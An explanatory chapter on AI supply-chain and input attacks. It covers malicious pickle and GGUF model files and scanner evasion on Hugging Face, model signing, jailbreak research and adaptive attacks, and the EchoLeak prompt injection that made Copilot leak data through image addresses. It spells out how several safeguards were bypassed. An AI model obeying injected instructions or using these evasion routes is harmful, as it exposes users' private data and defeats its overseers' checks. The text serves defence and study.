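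Pickle is designed to let a file call functions while it loads. Unless the loading program restricts which functions the file may call, an attacker can write a file that runs a system command during loading, with the same permissions as the user's program. The attack doesn't depend on a bug, and it works the same way whether the file holds a spam filter or a language model.

PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, saves models in a format that the security company ReversingLabs describes as basically a compressed pickle file. The Keras library's format is also risky because a saved model can include a type of layer that holds code.

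Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove this danger. A safetensors file has a header with the name, shape and type of each array, followed by the arrays' numbers. It contains no instructions, so the loading program has nothing to execute. But the format doesn't restrict how the model behaves, so a safetensors file can still contain a backdoored network. The format also covers only the weights, and a model usually comes with other files.

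HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack that used a file other than the model weights. The attackers copied the page of a genuine OpenAI model that removes personal information from text, and the page told users to set the model up by running a script that contained the attackers' code. On Windows, this installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The script fetched its commands from an outside website, so the attackers could change the payload without changing the repository. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented the attack, because the malicious code was in the script.

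The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the repository was downloaded about 244,000 times within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the number to make the model look trustworthy. Six more repositories contained a similar script.

### What hub scanners look for and miss

Hugging Face scans uploads for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords. Its pickle scanner, Picklescan, reads a file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they name with a list of dangerous ones. If it finds a match, the hub marks the file as unsafe, but at least in 2024 it still let people download such files. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which the hub had flagged a repository as unsafe but left it public. When Ali loaded the repository's files in a controlled test, they ran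 shell commands, read sensitive data and contacted outside servers.

Checking files against a list of dangerous functions misses any that aren't on the list. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx found several unlisted functions that could run code. JFrog uploaded a test model that reached a dangerous operation through an unlisted Python module, and the model's page showed no warning.

In January 2025, ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had got past the scanner in a different way. Their pickle files were broken partway through, after the harmful instructions. Picklescan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error and reported no danger. Python's loader runs instructions as it reads them, so it would have run the harmful ones before crashing at the broken part.

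The researchers confirmed this with a harmless pickle file that wrote text to disk. Picklescan flagged the intact file but missed the dangerous function in a version damaged near the end, even though both versions wrote the text. Hugging Face removed the two malicious models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. The models probably had few victims, because they used an unusual compression format that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method.

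Hugging Face could avoid the problem by banning pickle files, but many existing models use them. It scans the files instead, so people will probably keep finding new ways around the scanner.

Scanning a model only at upload also misses malicious changes made later. In November 2026, a security group called Malspark found five malicious repositories of models in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news article by 黃, reports that the attackers first published clean models, then altered them on 26 November after people had begun downloading them.

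### How many malicious files there are

Two later counts also come from JFrog. Its *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports one, and Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites the other, which is the earlier of the two. The table compares both with the 2024 count and the Malspark scan.

| Date | Malicious items found | Size of the search or the hub | Who counted |
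|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100 models | Not stated | JFrog |
| Undated | 400 models | Over 1 million models | JFrog, cited by Trend Micro |
| 2025 | 495 models | The hub gained 1.4 million models that year | JFrog |
| November 2026 | 5 repositories | 3.27 million public repositories | Malspark |

The undated count works out to one malicious model in 2,500, and the Malspark count to one repository in about 650,000. Malspark's published tool searches GGUF files for hidden programs and suspicious chat templates, so its count probably leaves out malicious pickles, and the lower rate doesn't mean that the hub became hundreds of times safer. The hub also grew quickly, and the counts may cover different numbers of models, so the increase from 100 to 495 doesn't establish that the hub became more dangerous either.

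Downloads are also a poor measure of harm. The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later. In the main campaign, the attackers had attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, where the software that runs the model ignores it. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news article, explains that just chatting with the model did not infect anyone. The victim also had to run a command that an altered chat template made the model include in its answers.

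Some attackers use the hub only to advertise malware. In late November 2026, JFrog found at least 3,501 Hugging Face pages that led visitors to malware on an outside site, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Counting these pages as malicious models would make infected model files seem far more common than they are.

### Signing a model, step by step

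A scanner searches a file for known dangers. A signature lets the downloader check who published the file and whether anyone has changed it since. Unlike a hash on the hub's page, a signature still works when an intruder can edit that page. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and a stolen access token may be enough to alter one publisher's models. In 2025, JFrog found 524 Hugging Face tokens that people had accidentally left in public software packages, and 454 of them still worked.

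Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool for signing models of any size and format. A working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed it, with members from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. The process has five steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash $h_i = H(f_i)$ of every file $f_i$ in the release, including the weights, tokenizer, configuration and chat template.
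2. The publisher lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, $M$.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, $\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(M)$, and stores the result in a separate file.
4. The downloader uses the matching public key to check the signature, and checks that the key belongs to the expected publisher.
5. The downloader hashes each received file $f_i'$ and compares the result with the manifest.

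The downloader should load the model only if

$$\text{Verify}_{pk}(M, \sigma) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad H(f_i') = h_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file with the same hash, so the comparison exposes any change to a listed file. The downloader must also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list, or an attacker could add a script. The check has to come before loading, since a malicious pickle runs its code while the program loads it.

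The fourth step is difficult if the downloader doesn't know which key belongs to whom. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, solves this. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the signing key to that account. It also records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, as *model-signing 1.1.1*, the tool's documentation, explains. Publishers can watch the log for signatures that someone else has made in their name.

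### What provenance and a bill of materials add

Build provenance is a signed record of how the publisher made the model, including which code ran, on which system and with which inputs. A signature on a manifest doesn't provide this information. Google (2023) proposed signing models with Sigstore and using SLSA, a framework that grades how well software makers protect and document their build process.

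An AI bill of materials lists a model's components, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries. CycloneDX, a standard format for these lists, covers models and datasets. If someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, a company with bills of materials can look up which of its models were trained on it.

Both records depend on the publisher's honesty and knowledge. A developer can truthfully list a dataset without knowing that someone has poisoned it. Signing the records prevents other people from altering them later, which is the aim of *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group.

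### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose the boiler company wants to download a language model whose developer signs every release. A republisher copies the model, changes the weights and uploads it under a similar name. If he keeps the developer's manifest, the hash of the weights no longer matches the one listed there. If he puts the new hash in the manifest, the developer's signature is no longer valid. He can sign the new manifest with his own key, which produces a mathematically valid signature that carries his identity. The company will catch this last change only if it checks that the signer is the developer, rather than accepting any valid signature.

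Now suppose that nobody tampers with the release, but the developer has unknowingly trained a backdoor into the model from poisoned data. The company downloads the model and finds that the signature, the signer's identity and every hash are correct. It still receives the backdoor, because these checks only confirm that the files are the ones the developer released.

The company therefore needs behavioural integrity as well as file integrity (also called model integrity). Behavioural integrity means that the model does what its maker intended and has no hidden behaviour. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) blurs the two when it describes a signature as confirming that the model is what its creators intended, because the developer in this example never intended a backdoor. The signing tool's documentation makes a narrower claim, that nobody has tampered with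 the model "after training".

A file can also fail the signature check even though the model behaves well. Many people run quantized models, which store each weight with fewer bits to fit on an ordinary computer. Quantizing changes the weights file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap".

| | Model behaves as intended | Model has a hidden backdoor |
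|---|---|---|
| **Files match the developer's release** | A sound model passes the check | A model trained on poisoned data passes |
| **Files differ from the release** | An honest quantized copy fails | A republisher's altered copy fails |

A company that wants a quantized copy can accept a signature from whoever made it, but then it has to trust that person too.

Linking the signature to the training data would help, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is no efficient cryptographic way to do this. Even with such a link, which would show what data the developer used, someone would still have to find the poison in it. Trend Micro considers bills of materials and code analysis poorly suited to finding backdoors that come from training. That leaves the company with tests of the model's behaviour, which are unreliable when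 it doesn't know the trigger.

### Vulnerable libraries

A sound and properly signed model still runs on other people's software. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced the components of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. The applications relied on 8,862 libraries, counting each version separately and including libraries that other libraries need. The researchers found 1,229 known vulnerabilities in the libraries, compared with 325 reported problems in models, 50 in applications and 18 in datasets. (The paper gives a total of 1,555, but these numbers add up to 1,622.)

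Public databases list vulnerabilities in libraries, but nothing comparable exists for models and datasets, so Ma and colleagues had to search user discussions for words such as "toxicity" and "security". Their count would therefore miss a poisoned dataset that nobody had noticed, and libraries aren't necessarily the weakest part of the chain.

The study also shows that it would be hard to write a bill of materials for many existing applications. Of the 3,859 applications, only 2,008 listed the models they used, and 308 directly mentioned a dataset. The researchers could recover many of the missing datasets from model descriptions, but users write those descriptions and may get them wrong.

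In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) examined 854 machine-learning code repositories and found clusters of vulnerabilities around particular libraries. The components behind the most severe vulnerabilities included TensorFlow and general software such as OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. The study's wider conclusions about which models attackers target need more caution, because it used a language model to extract threats from research papers and wrongly lists GPT-2 as a convolutional neural network.

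Attackers can't always exploit a known vulnerability. JFrog built tests for 337 software vulnerabilities published in 2025 and ran them on its customers' software. For 224 of the vulnerabilities, at most a fifth of the affected programs met the conditions for an attack. These figures cover software in general, but they suggest that counting vulnerabilities also overstates the risk to language-model applications.

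### How far signing has spread

Some publishers now sign their models routinely, including NVIDIA, which signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Fewer downloaders seem to check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that verifying a signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step. Red Hat distributes a tool that can verify signatures automatically before a model starts, but an operator has to label the applications that need the check.

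*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release, because they expect people to keep editing templates and configuration files. The paper's attack used unsigned files of this kind. Signing the entire release and verifying the signature before use would have prevented the attack.

Many companies are exposed to these gaps. In JFrog's survey of 1,508 security, development and operations professionals, 53% said their organisation ran AI models on its own systems in some form, and 97% claimed to have certified model governance. JFrog doubts the second figure because it found 495 malicious models, but finding malicious files on a public hub doesn't measure how carefully any particular company checks its downloads.

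### The five questions for malicious model files

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who attacks? | Anyone with an account on the hub, or someone who has taken over a publisher's account |
| What can they change? | Any file in the release, including the weights, scripts and settings; they need no access to the training |
| At what stage? | Distribution, with the harm starting when someone loads the model or runs a script that came with it |
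| Who is harmed? | The owner of the computer, and anyone whose data or accounts it can reach |
| Where can a defence act? | At the hub, through scanning and removal; in the choice of file format; and at the download, through signature checks and loading the model on an isolated machine |

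## From adversarial images to jailbreaks

A jailbreak, like an adversarial example, works through the input to a finished model. It needs no access to the training data or the model file. Researchers therefore first tried the image attack methods on language models, but the methods worked much less well there. Writing both problems mathematically helps explain why.

### The image problem

A digital picture stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. In the standard research exercise, the attacker may change each number by at most 8, or 8/255 when the scale runs from 0 to 1. That is about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the picture, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $d$ for the attacker's changes. The attacker wants to solve

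$$\max_{d}\; L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |d_i| \leq \tfrac{8}{255} \text{ for every } i.$$

A made-up classifier for pictures of four pixels shows how this works. It computes the score

$$s = 2p_1 - p_2 + 3p_3 - 2p_4 - 30$$

from the four brightness levels and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. A picture with levels 120, 100, 80 and 150 scores $240 - 100 + 240 - 300 - 30 = 50$, so it is a stop sign. The attacker lowers the pixels that raise the score and raises the ones that lower it, each by 8. The new levels are 112, 108, 72 and 158, the score is $224 - 108 + 216 - 316 - 30 = -14$, and the classifier answers "speed limit".

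Of the 16 ways to move all four pixels by exactly 8 levels, only this one changes the answer. Random guessing would usually miss it, but an attacker who knows the classifier's weights can find it immediately. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each pixel to increase the loss. An attack program takes a small step in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, keeping every pixel within 8 levels of its original value. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that programs of this kind need little computation and break image defences far more effectively than any person could.

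The limit of 8 also makes guarantees possible. No permitted change can lower the toy classifier's score by more than $8 \times (2+1+3+2) = 64$, so a picture that scores 70 is safe from every attack within the rules, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A certified defence gives this kind of guarantee for a real network.

Real attackers don't have to stay within 8 levels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of threat model "highly limited" but defends it as an exercise, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker.

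### The jailbreak problem

Let $M(t)$ be a language model's reply to the text $t$, and $q$ a request that the developer wants it to refuse. A judge $J$, which may be a person or another model, returns 1 if the reply gives harmful help with $q$ and 0 if it doesn't. The jailbreaker's problem is to

$$\text{find any text } t \text{ such that } J\big(q, M(t)\big) = 1.$$

A jailbreak attacker can use any input, whereas an image attacker has to stay close to the original picture because the right answer depends on it. If the attacker repaints a cat as a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. Instructions for a weapon are forbidden whatever the user typed, so a jailbreak has no original text to stay close to. Rando and colleagues list role-play, social engineering, very long inputs and strings of gibberish among the attacks that have worked. Some studies also let the attacker fine-tune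 the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier because the attacker could simply train it to be inaccurate.

Without a limit, it is also hard to say which attacks should count. If a user supplies a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the request satisfies the formula, but the user learns nothing new and the exchange reveals no weakness worth fixing.

Jailbreaks also lack the exact loss that attacks on classifiers use. A classifier's loss is a formula that a computer can differentiate, but nobody has such a formula for how harmful a paragraph is. Researchers instead optimise a stand-in, such as the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to help. A model may begin that way and then write something useless, or give harmful help without any such opening.

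Even with a good stand-in model, text is difficult to search. A pixel value can change slightly, from 120 to 121, but a token can only be replaced with a different token. The gradient may point towards an improvement that no token provides, and changing a single word can alter the whole reply. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different strings of 20 tokens.

Zou and colleagues nevertheless got a gradient-guided search to work in 2023. It found suffixes, mostly meaningless to humans, that made chat models comply when a user added them to a forbidden request. According to Nasr and colleagues, finding one 20-token suffix takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each). The result started a large body of work on automated jailbreaks, but Rando and colleagues describe this kind of search as extremely inefficient and close to random.

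### Judges that make mistakes

Even people can find it hard to tell whether a reply is harmful. A reader without expert knowledge may not know whether bomb-making instructions would work. The language models that usually act as judges also make mistakes, and attackers may be able to fool them. If a developer filters replies with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful replies, and the defence may then get a nearly perfect score.

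*AgenticRed* (2026), which describes an automated system for designing jailbreak attacks, also compares a widely used judge with human labels. The judge comes from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and five people labelled 200 replies for the comparison. They agreed with 91% of the judge's "successes" (a precision of 0.91). The judge's F1 score, which combines precision with recall, was 0.92. These two figures imply a recall of about 0.93, meaning that the judge caught about 93% of the real successes.

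That agreement is good, but it can break down when successful attacks are rare. Suppose a judge catches 93% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 replies are harmful, it flags 490, and 465 of those are harmful. If only 10 are harmful, it flags about 59, and only about 9 of those are harmful. The 5% is an assumption, but the effect is general. A judge accurate enough to test weak models can greatly overstate how often attacks succeed against strong ones. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this kind of reason.

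Harm also depends on what attackers can already do without the model. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale that grades jailbreaks for cyberattacks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

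If a jailbreak adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do, it gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would count as severe. The same output today would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. By contrast, when an image classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit, it is an error regardless of when it happens.

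The scale is a proposal and covers only cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others because the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks.

### Seven challenges

Rando and colleagues circulated their position paper in 2025 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They argue that the field's problems have become harder to define, to solve and to evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring little real progress. They don't think the first decade went well either, since the exercise with small pixel changes remains largely unsolved. Their comparison comes down to seven challenges:

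| | Challenge | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Defining success | A wrong label | A reply that somebody considers harmful |
| Define | Bounding the attack | A limit on each pixel | Any text, and sometimes changes to the weights |
| Define | Delimiting the data | Separate images in a known training set | Overlapping web text that developers rarely disclose |
| Solve | Searching for attacks | Follow the gradient | No reliable method |
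| Solve | Building principled defences | Certified defences, and training against the worst permitted change | Training against known attacks, and filters |
| Evaluate | Measuring harm and usefulness | Accuracy on a test set | Fallible judges and open-ended tasks |
| Evaluate | Reproducing results | A fixed model that researchers can inspect | Often a private model that its developer updates without notice |

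Rando and colleagues apply the list to six research areas. Jailbreaks face every challenge except delimiting the data, which matters mainly when an attack or defence concerns particular training examples. Poisoning and backdoors, including backdoors that switch off refusals, face all seven. Membership inference, the attempt to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text, faces only three.

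Usefulness is on the list because a model that refuses every request is safe from jailbreaks. A test of a defence must also measure how much the model still helps with ordinary requests.

### Four objections and the replies

One of the four alternative views discussed in the position paper is that the problems look harder because researchers have stopped working on toy versions. On this view, they could have studied a limited text problem, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but chose to study real attackers instead. Rando and colleagues don't really dispute this. They recommend that researchers say whether they aim to expose a real danger or to gain scientific understanding. Researchers with the first aim can leave "harm" somewhat vague, but those with the second should pick a problem they can define exactly. This is sensible, though the adversarial-image problem was exactly defined and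 researchers still haven't produced a fully robust classifier.

Others think that jailbreaks could be easier to stop than adversarial images. An image classifier must answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat, whereas a language model could refuse to explain how to make explosives in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Some researchers try to detect the forbidden behaviour from the model's internal activity. Rando and colleagues also doubt this approach, because later attacks defeated similar detectors for adversarial images, and some of the detectors for language models have already failed.

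A third view is that companies don't need a robust model if they surround it with enough filters and monitoring. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are complicated and secret.

Finally, many people in the field believe it is already making progress, since each generation of models is harder to attack than the last. The paper argues that attacks may succeed less often on average while a determined attacker still gets through. This disagreement depends most on recent evidence, and much has changed since 2025.

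### People against automated search

The position paper says that manual attacks still outperform automated ones on language models, and that optimisation can't find many of the best attacks. If so, developers can't measure the worst case by running a program, the way they can with images.

The best direct comparison comes from Nasr and colleagues, who held an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, because a success by any one of them counted. The exercise also involved AI agents, and the paper counts human successes only against prompt-injection defences, so it is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

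Automated attacks then improved quickly. *AgenticRed* reports a 100% success rate on HarmBench for several commercial models, including GPT-5.1, although given its judge's precision, some of those successes may not be real. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports a fully automated attack that got past Constitutional Classifiers, the filters around Anthropic's models, and the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic knew of no earlier automated attack without inside access that had beaten its filters, and OpenAI knew of none that had beaten its own without starting from attacks written by people.

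AI agents can now also invent the attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they designed algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. On one open model, the new algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of a set of dangerous requests, compared with at most 50% for existing ones. These attacks required full access to the model's weights, and *Claudini* compared them with other algorithms, not with people.

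The 2025 claim is therefore too strong for 2026. Programs can find jailbreaks that defeat leading commercial filters, which Rando and colleagues had reason to doubt when they wrote. But people beat leading defences before a program did, and developers still rely on human testers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) tested the next version of Anthropic's filters with human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. British and American government institutes also tested versions of it. Finding out whether experts or the newest programs are better at jailbreaking would require giving both the same target, time and budget.

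*Boundary Point* also slightly eases the worry about secret systems. Its attack worked without access to either filter's internals, so outsiders can show that a closed system fails. They still can't easily find out why it fails or check whether a later version fixes the flaw.

### Adaptive attacks, then and now

Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. The principle dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to machine learning. A defence may keep a small secret, such as a new random number for each input, but its inventor must assume that the attacker knows the method.

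Image researchers learned this through repeated failures. Many early defences stopped the standard attacks by making the gradient useless, which is called gradient masking. Suppose the four-pixel classifier revealed only its label, not its score. Changing one pixel slightly would usually leave the label the same, so the gradient would be zero and a gradient attack would fail. But the altered picture would still fool the classifier. An attacker who knows about the masking can estimate the missing gradient from many queries or use a different loss. Attackers broke a series of published defences this way.

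In 2019, Carlini and colleagues asked anyone proposing a defence to try as hard as they could to break it with attacks designed for it. Running existing attacks with standard settings wasn't enough, because their designers had tuned them against older defences.

Language-model researchers often neglected this advice. Nasr and colleagues found that many tested a defence on a fixed list of old jailbreaks, or ran a general-purpose attack without adapting it. They call this strictly worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

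Ten of the 12 defences mainly address prompt injection. The two aimed at jailbreaks did no better. One adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent harmful replies, and an adapted attack succeeded against it 98% of the time on HarmBench. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains the model on examples of attacks, and the adapted attack always succeeded. Image researchers had likewise found that training on a fixed collection of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Training helped image classifiers only when the program searched for new attacks against the current model at every stage.

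Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and some of the attacks used information that an ordinary user wouldn't have. They argue that a defence isn't secure if anyone with a cluster of processors can break it in a day. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness. But the success of these attacks doesn't show that the 12 defences are worthless against casual users, and Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping filters as one layer of protection.

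### The average and the worst case

For an image classifier, Carlini and colleagues define the worst-case loss under a limit $\epsilon$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \epsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the altered picture $x'$ is from the original. The expectation is an average over pictures, which a few hundred samples can estimate. The maximum is the worst permitted change to each picture, and sampling can't find it reliably. If a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an attacker may find it by looking for it.

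This lesson applies to language models without much change. If each jailbreak attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, the model resists all $n$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a model that resists 99% of single attempts, this probability is 90% after 10 attempts and 37% after 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each refusal, and some requests may be much easier than others. Still, a 99% refusal rate may offer very little protection if the attacker can keep trying.

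Certified bounds did not carry over to jailbreaks. The toy classifier's guarantee came from adding up everything the attacker was allowed to do, and nobody can list everything a jailbreaker might do. A researcher could perhaps certify that a model refuses a particular request after any change of up to three words, but an attacker would write something else. Such a result might still be scientifically useful, as Rando and colleagues suggest, because a model that fails the limited test is not robust to unlimited text.

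### Jailbreak resistance in 2026

Developers publish a system card with each major model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. The robustness tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) apply some of these lessons. The tests exclude the filters that normally surround the model, so they measure one layer of protection.

The simpler test uses a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and cyberattacks, and scores the model by the share it refuses. Other AI models, instructed to break earlier OpenAI models, wrote the prompts. Half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. That half checks whether Astra resists unfamiliar attacks or has only learned to recognise familiar ones.

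In the harder test, automated attackers hold a conversation with the model and adapt to its replies. OpenAI reports the result as a function of the number of attempts, $n$, that an attacker gets, and the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$. This measure is much closer to the worst case than an average refusal rate, although it covers only the attackers that OpenAI built. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests.

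In a separate post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement may partly reflect how OpenAI chose the tests. According to the system card, earlier models score low on its fixed set of prompts because the prompts were designed to break them, and the same could be true of the cyberattack tests.

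Anthropic tests harmful requests both as single messages and as longer conversations. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 says the model handled them better on Anthropic's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. A resistance figure therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model. The boiler company writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume its assistant will match the published results.

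A newer model isn't always more resistant. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to believe users who claimed authorisation without proof.

Average rates also don't show how much a single jailbreak can do. Anthropic is most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. One of these could matter more than thousands of jailbreaks that each work once.

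The independent study *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three judge models voted on every apparent success. Attacks that disguise a request in a fixed way almost never worked. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the requests (about 900). That rate can't be compared directly with the 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse, because the attacks, requests and scoring all differ.

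These results support both sides of the fourth objection. Models have become much better at refusing known attacks, and OpenAI's tests with unfamiliar attackers suggest that some of the improvement is general. But an adaptive attacker still succeeds often enough to matter, and there is no certified bound on how much a stronger one could achieve.

### The five questions for adversarial images and jailbreaks

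| Question | Adversarial image | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks? | Someone who supplies or alters the picture | The user, perhaps with an automated attack program |
| What can they change? | In the standard exercise, every pixel by a small amount | Their own messages, without limit; with an open model, also the weights |
| At what stage? | Use | Use |
| Who is harmed? | Whoever relies on the label | Usually people outside the conversation, and the developer's reputation |
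| Where can a defence act? | In training against the worst permitted change, and in certified bounds | In refusal training, in filters on messages and replies, and in limits on accounts; a company that runs a downloaded model must supply the filters and limits itself |

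## An email that made an AI assistant leak data: EchoLeak

Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection can come from someone who has never used the model. In January 2025, researchers at the security start-up Aim Security found that an email from a stranger could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's private data. Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). They reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it before they published their findings in June 2025.

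### What the sender controlled and what Copilot could read

The sender controlled only the text of an email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the email could come from any outside address, and that the sender didn't need an account at the company or the ability to type into Copilot.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation to draw on the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. The attack could steal only what was in the model's input when Copilot answered. This included the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and details that Copilot loads in advance, such as the names of the user and the company.

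For the attack to work, the employee had to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot's search had to pick up the stranger's email. "Zero-click" means only that the employee didn't have to click on anything.

An email about one subject would match few questions. Many search systems cut long documents into pieces, turn each piece into a list of numbers called an embedding, and retrieve the pieces whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked, but guessed that it was similar. They wrote a long email with sections on many everyday office subjects and repeated their instructions in each section. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various subjects.

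The researchers also considered a method closer to an adversarial example. Swapping or adding a few characters can change a text's embedding a lot, though a language model can probably still read the text. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science, scored higher. An attacker could alter copies of the same instructions this way so that their embeddings spread across many subjects. The researchers didn't use this method on Copilot because they didn't know its embedding model.

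### How the data got out

Copilot couldn't send email, so the attack used the answer it displayed to the employee. A browser automatically requests each picture on a web page from the picture's address, and whoever runs the server there can read the whole request. The email's instructions made Copilot include a picture in its answer and write the most sensitive information from its input into the picture's address. The browser then sent the data out when it tried to load the picture.

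Microsoft had safeguards against several parts of this, and the researchers got past all of them:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions in incoming text | The email seemed to address its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| A filter that removes outside links and pictures from answers | It recognised the usual way of writing them but not a less common one |
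| A list of the sites from which the browser may load pictures | One of the listed Microsoft services would fetch other addresses on request |
| References that show which documents an answer used | The email asked its reader never to refer to it |

The attack took several attempts to develop. An early version required the employee to click a link, and a later one required them to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar website. The final version required neither.

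Getting past the classifier was an ordinary evasion attack, like the misspelled words spammers used in 2004. But this classifier's task is harder than a spam filter's, because the words alone may not show whether a message is an attack. "Please compile the project files" is a normal request to a colleague, but it becomes an attack when a model acts on it for a stranger. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training such a classifier.

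Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

He also says that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products, so some claims about EchoLeak's novelty look too strong. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call the attack the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, but researchers had demonstrated data theft from Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023 and from Slack's assistant in 2024. A better argument for EchoLeak's novelty is that it needed no click and could take anything in the model's input.

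### Severity, exploitation and repair

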